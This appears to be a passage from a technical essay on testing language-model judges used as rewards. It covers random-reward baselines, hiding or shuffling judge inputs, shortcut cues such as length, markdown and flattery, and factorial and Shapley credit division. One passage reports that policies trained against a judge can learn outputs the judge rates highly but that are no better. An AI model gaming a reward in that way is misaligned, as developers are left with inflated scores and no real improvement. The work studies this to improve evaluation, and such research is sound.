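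If an agent improves under random rewards, that improvement did not need the judge's information, though the judge may still have had useful information to give. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the reward based on reference answers was about as informative as such a reward can be, yet a coin-flip reward produced three quarters of its gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the same kind of reference-based reward added 79.5 points and a coin-flip reward added 4.3. Because the effect of random rewards depends on the model being trained, a judge should be tested on a model that they do not help.

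Suppose a language-model judge raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 22 points. Random rewards raise it by nearly as much, so the gain is poor evidence for the judge. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability. If the judge also raised an OLMo2 model's score by 10 points where random rewards produced no gain, the agent's prior training alone could not explain the result. The judge might still only be passing on human engineering, so the test should also compare it with a simple rule, such as the format reward.

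It also takes enough runs to show that the agent doesn't improve under random rewards. If none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Comparing the best of eight random-reward runs with the best of four runs with the judge is unfair, because the larger group has more chances of a lucky result. The mean, the spread and the number of runs that got worse are more informative than the best run.

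## Changing or hiding what the judge reads

The tests so far replace the judge or its reward and leave the human-written captions unchanged. An investigator can also keep the judge and change what it reads. Each kind of change removes something different, as these invented variations on the NetHack message "You kill the newt!" show.

| Change | Example | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide part of the input | "You kill it!" | One fact |
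| Use an identifier | "Event 17" | The meaning of the words, but not the sorting of states into events |
| Shuffle | The same message on randomly chosen screens | The link between words and events, but not how often each message appears |
| Swap meanings | A rule that "kill" now means "heal" | The help it normally gets from habit |
| Edit one fact | "You kill the kitten!" | Nothing, but the right verdict may change |

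Shuffles and swaps replace the right content with wrong content, so they measure how sensitive the judge is to content. Using identifiers instead comes closer to a neutral reference condition.

### Hiding part of the input

Partial-input tests became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers trained classifiers that saw only the hypotheses. Doing the task properly requires the premise, but the classifiers still did much better than the 33% expected from guessing, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in the wording. Contradictions, for example, often contained words like "nobody".

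In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) hid the image from judges that compare two answers to a question about it. The table gives the share of pairs in two benchmarks on which each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
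| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

Removing the image lowered accuracy by about four points at most. The judges may have made little use of the image, but in one benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, they also needed it less than it seems. In 68% of its pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, which a judge can often recognise from the text alone. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was the worse one half the time, accuracy with the image fell to around 55%. The result of a partial-input test therefore depends on the test set as well as the judge.

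Newer judges seem to use the image more, at least on questions chosen to depend on it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a single answer was right, and measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$d'=z(R_{\text{wrong}})-z(R_{\text{right}})$$

$R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A judge that rejects both kinds equally often has a $d'$ of zero. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered $d'$ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and accompanying text.

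Replacing a caption with the image it describes gives the judge the same facts without the work that went into describing them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports such a test, in which a model wrote most of the captions. The judge assessed 12,000 answers that another model had given when the image was blank or was the wrong one for the question. Its verdicts were the same with captions as with images in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, when the wrong image came from the same domain as the right one, because captions are least able to distinguish such images. Using captions instead of images evidently had little effect on the verdicts, though agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

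### Replacing words with identifiers

Replacing a message with an identifier hides what the message means but still shows when the same event happens again. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used identifiers to investigate why messages help agents explore. Its 13 tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with doors and keys, and MiniHack, a set of small challenges built on NetHack. No foundation model judged the messages, and the networks that read them learned from scratch, so the experiment shows what messages can contribute without an AI judge.

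Mu and colleagues added messages to two existing methods:

- **AMIGo** has a teacher network that sets the agent goals, such as reaching a particular square, and makes them harder as the agent improves. In the new version, L-AMIGo, the goals are messages such as "open the red door".
- **NovelD** rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a more novel one. L-NovelD adds a bonus for novel messages.

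Messages raised the average task reward from 0.57 to 0.84 for AMIGo and from 0.41 to 0.76 for NovelD, out of a maximum of 1.

The researchers then replaced every message with a *one-hot* identifier, a list of zeros with a single 1 in a different place for each message. "Go to the red door" and "go to the blue door" share most of their words, but their identifiers are no more similar than those of any other two messages. The agents stayed competitive. L-NovelD's scores did not differ significantly between words and identifiers, while L-AMIGo scored 0.20 (32%) higher with the real wording.

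Mu and colleagues concluded that language helped mainly by sorting a huge number of states into far fewer events. A larger world has many more states but hardly any more kinds of message. The results for L-NovelD fit their conclusion well. On the smallest version of a key-finding task, NovelD scored 0.88 and L-NovelD 0.90. On the largest, NovelD scored 0.00 and L-NovelD 0.88.

L-AMIGo fits the conclusion less well. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.84 gives it about 0.64 with identifiers, only 0.07 above AMIGo without messages, which could be chance. By that estimate, about three quarters of L-AMIGo's gain came from the wording. A network that has learned to reach the red door can use the words that goal shares with reaching the yellow door.

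People had already sorted what happens in MiniGrid and MiniHack into events. MiniGrid's messages came from a grammar with 652 possible sentences, and MiniHack's came from NetHack's own code. Mu and colleagues also replaced all numbers in the MiniHack messages with one symbol, removed random names and allowed at most 100 different messages per task. Identifiers preserve all these choices, so an agent's success with them may still depend heavily on human engineering.

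But the messages did not mark which events mattered. A typical MiniGrid task required only 6 to 12 of the 652 sentences. Agents that received a fixed reward for every message did worse than agents with no added reward, because they kept returning to the nearest wall or door.

Replacing the messages with identifiers would leave Llama 2 with no basis for ranking them. The closest equivalent in the Motif experiments is the agent that earned the same score for every message. That agent failed to find the Oracle, which suggests that the designers' division into events was not enough by itself on that task.

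### Shuffling the descriptions

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, kept the words and scrambled the division into events. Their agents learned to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a toy in a simulated house. The simulator's software described each view in a caption, such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." A separate network learned to predict the caption from the image, and the agent's intrinsic reward was that network's error:

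$$r_{\text{int}}=-\log P(\text{caption}\mid\text{image})$$

Familiar scenes become predictable and stop paying, which pushes the agent towards scenes that the network cannot yet describe.

For the shuffled version, Tam and colleagues built a false captioner in three steps:

1. A fixed random network turns each image into a single number.
2. The range of numbers is cut into intervals, one for each caption. Their widths make each caption appear as often as it did for an agent trained with the real captions.
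3. Each image receives the caption that belongs to its interval.

A view of a bathtub might now have a caption about a train, but the captions as a whole contain the same words at the same frequencies as before. Images that the random network represents similarly still tend to share a caption.

Agents explored less effectively with the shuffled captions. They learned to lift objects faster than agents rewarded for visual novelty, but failed at putting and finding. Tam and colleagues plotted the gap between real and shuffled captions without quantifying it. They report that agents rewarded for novel captions learned to lift 33% faster than agents rewarded for novel images, but that comparison doesn't involve shuffling. It measures the full benefit of captions, including the benefit of having fewer categories.

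The shuffle was an imperfect control. It preserved how often each caption appeared, but the false captions may have changed more erratically as the agent turned its head. On the finding task, both versions also used the same training settings, which may have suited the real captions better.

These results are compatible with those of Mu and colleagues. Agents given identifiers still did fairly well, having lost the wording but kept a sensible division into events. Agents given shuffled captions failed the harder tasks, since the division was arbitrary even though the wording remained. Any coarse division seems to help a little, and one that follows the events people would pick out seems to help much more. People had designed that division in both experiments, so they would already have done much of the work for a judge reading such descriptions.

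Human descriptions can also enter through a pretrained model, so removing captions from the input doesn't remove them all. In a simulated city, agents seeking novel views visited 83 areas per episode on average. With the simulator's captions, they visited 225 to 241. Agents without those captions still visited 153 to 162 if they measured novelty with an image network trained on other pictures and their captions.

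### Swapping meanings

A judge with a rubric may apply it as written or give the verdict it would have given anyway. The two are hard to tell apart when the rubric agrees with the judge's habits. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between them using computer programs, where the right answer is certain.

In one study, 11 language models received short programs, along with formal rules defining every symbol, and had to give the final value of each variable. In one condition, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols and took on their usual meanings. The table shows the share of programs that five of the models got completely right.

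| Model | No rules | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 77% | 3% |

GPT-5 mini got every program right without any rules, so its perfect score with the standard rules is no evidence that it used them. The altered conditions are more informative. QwQ scored 12 points lower when the symbols were unfamiliar, which is roughly the effect of unfamiliarity alone. It scored another 79 points lower when familiar symbols had new meanings, which is roughly the effect of its habit of reading them the usual way.

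The size of that pull depends on the notation. QwQ's score with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71% when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a second formal notation. Current models would probably handle these short programs well, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had little trouble with the swap.

Swapping meanings can also show which part of a system interprets them. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. They then trained probes on the model's internal numbers to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. But the model might have stored only a list of commands, and the probe might have computed where they led.

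Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, for example by exchanging left and right turns, and worked out where the robot would have gone. They then trained new probes to read the resulting states from the same internal numbers. If the model had stored only the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the simplest probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.3% when left and right were swapped, and to 53.1% under a more thorough reassignment. The most powerful probe fell only from 82.3% to 80.6% after the left-right swap, probably because it could do more of the conversion itself.

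### Editing one fact

The most precise test changes a single detail. Some edits should not change the verdict, and *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tests one of them. Thirteen judges were told to classify phrases such as "kicked the bucket" as literal or figurative in a given sentence and to ignore any image.

Adding an image that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the image changed 11.6%. The labels did not follow the pictures, since only 37% of the differences between the labels for the two images went towards the meaning shown.

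Overall agreement with people hardly changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The changes for better and worse cancelled out, so comparing overall scores would have missed them. The same could be true of the small differences Zou and colleagues found when they removed the image, since a judge can change its verdict on many pairs and still have similar accuracy.

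Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer fixed and added a plausible explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges' rejection rate fell from 42% to 30% for wrong answers and from 23% to 13% for right ones. These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.54 before and 0.60 after. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell them apart. An explanation taken from a different question raised the rejection rate for right answers by 31 points, so the judges were responding to what the explanations said.

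Omar and colleagues point out that a judge can pass a test of irrelevant edits by ignoring its input. An investigator therefore also needs edits that should change the verdict. For example, changing "You kill the newt!" to "You slay the newt!" should make no difference to Motif's judge, but changing it to "You kill the kitten!" should change the verdict if the kitten is the player's pet. The opposite-goals test in NetHack came close to this, but people changed the labelled examples along with the goal.

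The pass rates for irrelevant and relevant edits should stay separate, because very different judges can have the same average. A judge that always gives the same verdict passes every irrelevant edit and fails every relevant one, so it averages 50%. A judge that chooses between two verdicts by coin flip also averages about 50%, because it passes about half of each kind.

### Unfamiliar inputs and remembered answers

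A competent judge can fail these tests because the altered input is strange. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used machine-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on these programs fell from 55% with the usual symbols to 23% with unfamiliar ones, although the programs did the same things. A judge that does badly with renamed messages may still understand the originals well.

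Before the main experiment, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation by having them match formal rules with plain-language descriptions. Most scored close to 100%, so they could read individual rules, but keeping track of many new symbols through a long program is much harder. An investigator testing a judge could similarly ask it what each renamed message means before asking which is better.

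Familiar inputs can make a judge seem to use a part of the prompt that it ignored, because it may remember the answer from its training. Llama 2 already knew something about NetHack, so it might rank a message about a newt correctly by recalling advice to players. Jin and Rinard guarded against recall by including programs of fewer than six commands in their tests. Every program in the training data had at least six, so the model could not have memorised where the shorter ones led.

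An invented monster would guard against both problems in NetHack. The prompt would describe it in ordinary English, and editing one line would change it from dangerous to friendly. The monster could not have appeared in Llama 2's training data, and every word would keep its usual meaning. If editing that line changed how Llama 2 ranked "You kill the monster!", the change would have to come from the description.

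## Shortcuts found in language-model judges

A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with the right verdict in the test data but is not the reason for it. If longer essays are usually better, a judge that only counts words will often be right. Researchers have looked for shortcuts in the kinds of judges developers use, mostly by changing one part of the prompt or the answers at a time. They have also found prompts with so much human help that it is hard to see what the judge contributes.

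### Reference answers

Developers often have a language model mark answers as right or wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge that agrees with people on most answers is checking correctness, using questions that are hard to mark. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, taking about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers.

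Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, the judge saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The questions were sorted by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly. The judge was given either no reference answer, its own answer as a reference, or a human-written one.

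| Judge | Could answer: none | Own | Human | Could not answer: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed well with the experts on questions it could answer and poorly on questions it couldn't. Giving it human-written answers restored most of the agreement, so the questions it couldn't answer were not simply too hard to mark. However, the experts had the same answers when they marked, so any mistake in those answers could have misled both the experts and GPT-4o.

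Krumdick and colleagues also tested all five judges with several kinds of reference answer, using only the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference answer | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An answer taken from another question is a good baseline because it keeps the prompt's format but removes the useful content. Human-written answers have a predictive utility of 0.19 against this baseline. Their content sensitivity, measured against wrong answers, is 0.48, and the 0.29 difference is the harm the wrong answers do. The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so verified GPT-4o answers may be about as useful as human-written ones. People would still have to check the answers but might not have to write them.

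A judge given a human-written answer still has to compare it with a long response that may be worded quite differently. Krumdick and colleagues gave the same human-written answers to simpler methods that measure shared words or similarity of meaning, and even the worst language-model judge did better than all of them. So the judges did more than pass on the reference answers, at least compared with these methods. A rule that extracted the final figure from each answer would be a stronger baseline, since many of the finance questions require a calculation.

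A judge can also ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would get 50%, because half of the answers matched the new reference and half matched the old one. The judges did worst on answers that matched the new reference. GPT-4o probably accepted an answer only if it matched the reference and agreed with what the model had learned in training. When the new reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop almost disappeared.

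GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. On this task, then, it did little more than apply the reference answers, as instructed, and a text search for the reference answer might do nearly as well on such short factual questions. Lee and colleagues count overruling a wrong reference as a failure, but in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment it improves agreement with the experts. An investigator therefore has to decide beforehand whether the judge should apply the reference or find the correct answer.

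### Criteria and repeated scores

A prompt can also tell the judge what to look for. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026), who works at the evaluation company Composo AI, measured how much this helps. The benchmark has five categories of question, and each question comes with one good response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, scored every response from 1 to 10. The judge was right only if it scored the good response higher than the other three.

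Lail tried adding a one-sentence criterion for each category. For mathematics, Lail told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Lail also tried averaging eight of the judge's scores for each response. The table shows the percentage of questions the judge got right.

| Method | Overall | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
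| One score | 71.7 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 34.0 | 87.3 |
| One score with criterion | 74.7 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 32.1 | 90.6 |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5 | 86.7 | 81.8 | 74.9 | 44.7 | 92.1 |
| Mean of eight with criterion | 83.6 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

The 3.0 points from the criteria largely represent human judgment. Lail decided what mattered in each category and fixed the sentences before running the experiments, so they could not have been selected for working best. But the benchmark's labels determined which sentence the judge received, and ordinary questions have no such labels. The safety criterion also instructed the judge to look for appropriate refusals, which is how the benchmark defines a good response in that category.

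The model still had to check the solutions, since the mathematics criterion does not reveal which one is right. Part of that category's 12-point gain may come from undoing another human choice. The standard prompt lists creativity and level of detail among the things to consider, and these are poor guides to whether a proof is valid.

Lail did not test whether the content of the criteria mattered, for example by swapping them between categories or replacing them with a neutral sentence. A similar control changed the interpretation of another technique, in which the judge sees a good response with its score. An example from the same category raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.4%, but one from a different category raised it just as much, so knowledge of the category had not helped. Another useful test would be to have the model choose the criterion itself. If the gain remained, the benchmark's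 labels would explain little of it.

Averaging added 9.8 points without further human advice about what makes a response good. It used information in the model that a single whole-number score did not express. However, much of the gain may come from breaking ties, which averaging cut from 353 to 77 out of about 1,730 questions. If every tie were between the good response and one other, breaking ties at random would add about 10 points to the single-score result and about 2 to the averaged one. By that estimate, up to 8 of the 9.8 points could reflect a scoring rule that gives no credit for ties. The real share is probably smaller, because the good response will not have been part of every tie. Breaking ties at random in the single-score condition would show how much of the gain comes from the scoring rule.

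### Length and style

A judge that picks the longer or better-formatted answer may be responding to its content, since careful answers often have both features. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used three sets of answer pairs to separate the possibilities:

- Fifty pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple way of marking headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders.
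- Fifty pairs set a short answer against a version with added filler.
- Twenty-five pairs set a complete answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

In the first two columns of the table, a score of 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length | Chose the complete answer |
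|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% in the last column, so high scores there are not enough to show that all five judges recognise completeness. In the filler pairs, where the extra length added nothing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama still clearly favoured the longer answer. Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear preference, since values as small as −0.12 could be chance with 50 pairs. In 16 of the filler pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter, but Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length.

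Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced their preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. But it raised GPT-4o's preference for length from −0.04 to +0.26, so a fix that weakens the effect of one cue can strengthen the effect of another. If formatting should not count, removing it before the judge reads the answers is a more direct fix.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, distinguished shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, added a cue in favour of the worse answer, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. To test length, they had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. This overturned 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 30.5% of o4-mini's.

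Some of these changes probably come from instability in the judge. Across Zhou and colleagues' 12 cues, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 1,087 and 118, which suggests a much clearer bias towards the cues. For most of the cues, the researchers discarded any altered pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer chose the better answer. This guarded against edits that had changed which answer was better, but it may also have removed the most misleading examples.

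High accuracy on unaltered pairs did not guarantee resistance to the cues. Two reward models each got about 83% of the original pairs right, but the cues overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's. The difference matters in training because policies trained against a judge can learn to produce outputs that it rates highly but that are no better, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

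### The format of the verdict

A judge's verdict can also depend on the answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, yet answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These verdicts do not strictly conflict, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but a developer who tried only one format could get a misleading impression of the judge.

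Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause inside five open models. Their method compares pairs of prompts, one deserving a high rating and one a low rating, and estimates how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the difference. They measured a rating by its expected value,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability the model gives to rating $r$. They then traced the yes-or-no version of the same task. Some components mattered for both formats, mostly in the middle and later layers. Others, usually nearer the output, mattered for only one. The researchers concluded that a shared part of the model evaluates the text and separate parts turn the evaluation into a rating or a label.

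To test this, they recorded the activity of the shared components while a model processed a prompt that deserved the top rating. They then inserted that activity into the same model while it processed a yes-or-no prompt that it would normally answer "No". If the shared components carry the evaluation, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% of the time on the other. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed 97% of the time on sentence similarity but at most about 5% of the time on the other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed no more than 25% of the time on any task.

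The explanation is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but less certain for the other models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the output parts, and their other experiments adjusting the shared components support this. But they acknowledge that a failure could also mean that the supposedly shared activity depends on the format. Besides removing judgment, disabling the shared components lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical questions from 78% to 48%, though disabling an equal number of random components lowered it further, to about 20%.

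One fix is to read the evaluation from the model's internal state instead of asking for a verdict. On small sets of preference data, this beat the model's stated rating in four of the five models. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, the expected value of the rating worked better. Lail's average of eight sampled scores estimates the same kind of expected value, which may be why it recovered information that a single score lost.

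These results show that a judge's verdict can be worse than its underlying evaluation, so a judge may do worse than a simple rule only because people chose an unsuitable format. They do not show what the evaluation shared across formats depends on, and it could still be length.

### When a cue is fair evidence

People also like lists, and longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that uses these cues may be doing what a sensible person would do. Soumik tried to answer this objection by showing 30 of the markdown pairs to two people, one of them Soumik. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so this is weak evidence about what readers want. The judges' preference for markdown was also strongest for technical subjects, where headings and lists may well be more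 useful, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no preference for it.

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made 100 pairs of answers for each of five cues. The answers in each pair differed mainly in that cue, and three people judged every pair. Models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on structure in only about 15% of pairs, compared with more than half for vagueness and for unnecessary jargon. Language models used as evaluators preferred answers that flattered the user or agreed excessively in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred them in about half.

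The preference for structure is therefore much easier to defend than the preference for vagueness. But the low disagreement does not show that the models can distinguish when structure helps from when it doesn't. If people prefer the structured answer in 85% of pairs, a rule that always picks it will also differ from their choices only 15% of the time. Comparing the judge with that rule would show whether the judge adds anything.

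Agreement with people is also an incomplete test, because people can use shortcuts too. A judge may be right to favor a cue that improves the answer, as numbered steps can in instructions. An investigator can check this by testing whether readers make fewer mistakes when the same instructions are numbered. Asking readers which version they like would not be enough, because their preference could also come from a shortcut.

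A cue may instead be worth using because it is evidence of something else, as length is evidence of completeness. It should then matter less once the judge has better evidence. Suppose the longer of two answers is right 60% of the time. A judge that cannot tell which is right should lean towards the longer one. If the judge has a verified reference answer that settles the question, length should make no difference, and a judge that still prefers the longer answer is using a shortcut.

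The distinction matters for repairs because training a judge to ignore fair evidence could make it worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the cue was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Zhou and colleagues got a larger improvement by training a small judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of its correct verdicts that the cues overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the pairs containing cues reduced it only to 20.7%, so those pairs account for much of the improvement.

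After the full training, however, the judge did better on pairs with the misleading cues (77.4%) than on the original pairs (72.1%). For most of the cues, the test always added the cue to the worse answer, so a judge could score higher by treating the cue as a sign of a bad answer. The judge may have learned this shortcut, or it may have learned to ignore the cues. Adding the same cues to the better answers would show which, because a judge using the shortcut would start rejecting good answers.

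## Dividing credit when parts depend on each other

The tests so far change one thing at a time, such as the judge, the reward or the wording of a caption, and the effects they measure may not sum to the combined effect. Llama 2's ranking of NetHack messages is worth nothing without messages to rank, and the messages may be worth more with a good ranking. If an investigator removes each in turn, both measured losses include the value that the two produce together, so adding the losses counts that value twice.

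### Running all four combinations

A *factorial design* avoids the double counting by testing every combination of the parts. In an invented example, an agent plays a game with either raw screens or engineered captions as input. Its reward is either the judge's score or a fixed amount for anything new. The table gives the agent's average game score.

| Input | Constant reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|
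| Raw | 10 | 12 |
| Engineered | 40 | 60 |

The complete system scores 50 points more than the version with neither part. Removing the judge from the complete system lowers the score by 20 points, and removing the engineered features lowers it by 48. These losses add up to 68 points, or 136% of the whole gain. When each part is added separately to the version with neither, the features add 30 points and the judge adds 2, which leaves 18 of the 50 points unexplained.

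Those 18 points are the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one part depends on the other:

$$(60-40)-(12-10)=18$$

The removals count the interaction twice and the additions leave it out, so they total 50 + 18 and 50 − 18.

The judge therefore adds 20 points when captions are available and 2 when they aren't. The 20-point figure is relevant to a developer who already has the captions and is deciding whether to pay for a judge, while the 2-point figure is relevant to one who hopes to use the judge where nobody has written captions. An average of the two would mislead both developers.

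An interaction can also be negative. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect on performance because the other still does it. The credit measured by one-at-a-time ablations then adds up to less than 100%, and in the extreme case both parts look useless.

### Shapley shares

When people want shares that add up to the whole gain, they usually use a method from Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked out in 1953 how to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. They add the parts in every possible order and average the gain from adding each one.

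| Order | Features add | Judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Features first | 30 | 20 |
| Judge first | 48 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 39 | 11 |

Each part gets what it adds on its own plus half of the interaction, so the features get 30 + 9 = 39 and the judge gets 2 + 9 = 11. The shares total 50, as they should.

The judge's 11 points are the average of two effects. Adding the judge to the bare system raises the score by 2 points, and removing it from the agent lowers the score by 20. No two scores in the table differ by 11. The figure depends on splitting the interaction equally, which is a convention about fairness, and the four scores don't establish that half of the interaction belongs to the judge.

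The judge's share also depends on how finely the investigator divides the system. Suppose the engineered features are captions and a list of goals, and that either one alone is no better than raw input. The four scores in the first table stay the same, but there are now three parts and six orders. Although the system hasn't changed, splitting the human work in two lowers the judge's share from 11 to 8, and the captions and the goals get 21 each.

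The judge's share also depends on the choice of reference, as it did for the ladder of replacement judges. If a list of keywords replaces the constant reward, it scores 55 with the captions and still 10 with the raw screens, which contain no words to match. The judge then adds 5 points with captions and 2 without, so its share is 3.5 points.

The number of training runs is a further limit. A full design tests all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ parts, so eight parts would require 256 combinations, or 1,280 runs with five seeds each. To reduce the number of runs, an investigator can sample some of the orders at random or group the human choices into two or three parts. Grouping affects the shares, so the investigator should report how the choices were grouped.

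### Noise in the four scores

The scores in the example are averages over several training runs, and chance affects each one. Suppose the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 8 and each cell has five seeds. The standard errors are

$$\text{simple difference: } 8\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 5.1 \qquad\qquad \text{interaction: } 8\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}}\approx 7.2$$

The interaction is noisier because it combines four averages instead of two. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 3 to 33, so the experiment shows that the parts reinforce each other, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The judge's effect with captions lies between about 9 and 31. With raw input it lies between about −9 and 13, so the judge could be anywhere from mildly harmful to fairly useful there.

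The judge's Shapley share has a standard error of only 3.6 because it is calculated from all 20 runs. This makes it look like the best-established number in the experiment, but neither developer can use it to answer their question.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many seeds per cell. Detecting an interaction of 9 points as reliably as one of 18 would take four times as many seeds, or 20 per cell.

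### Simple search against a complex pipeline

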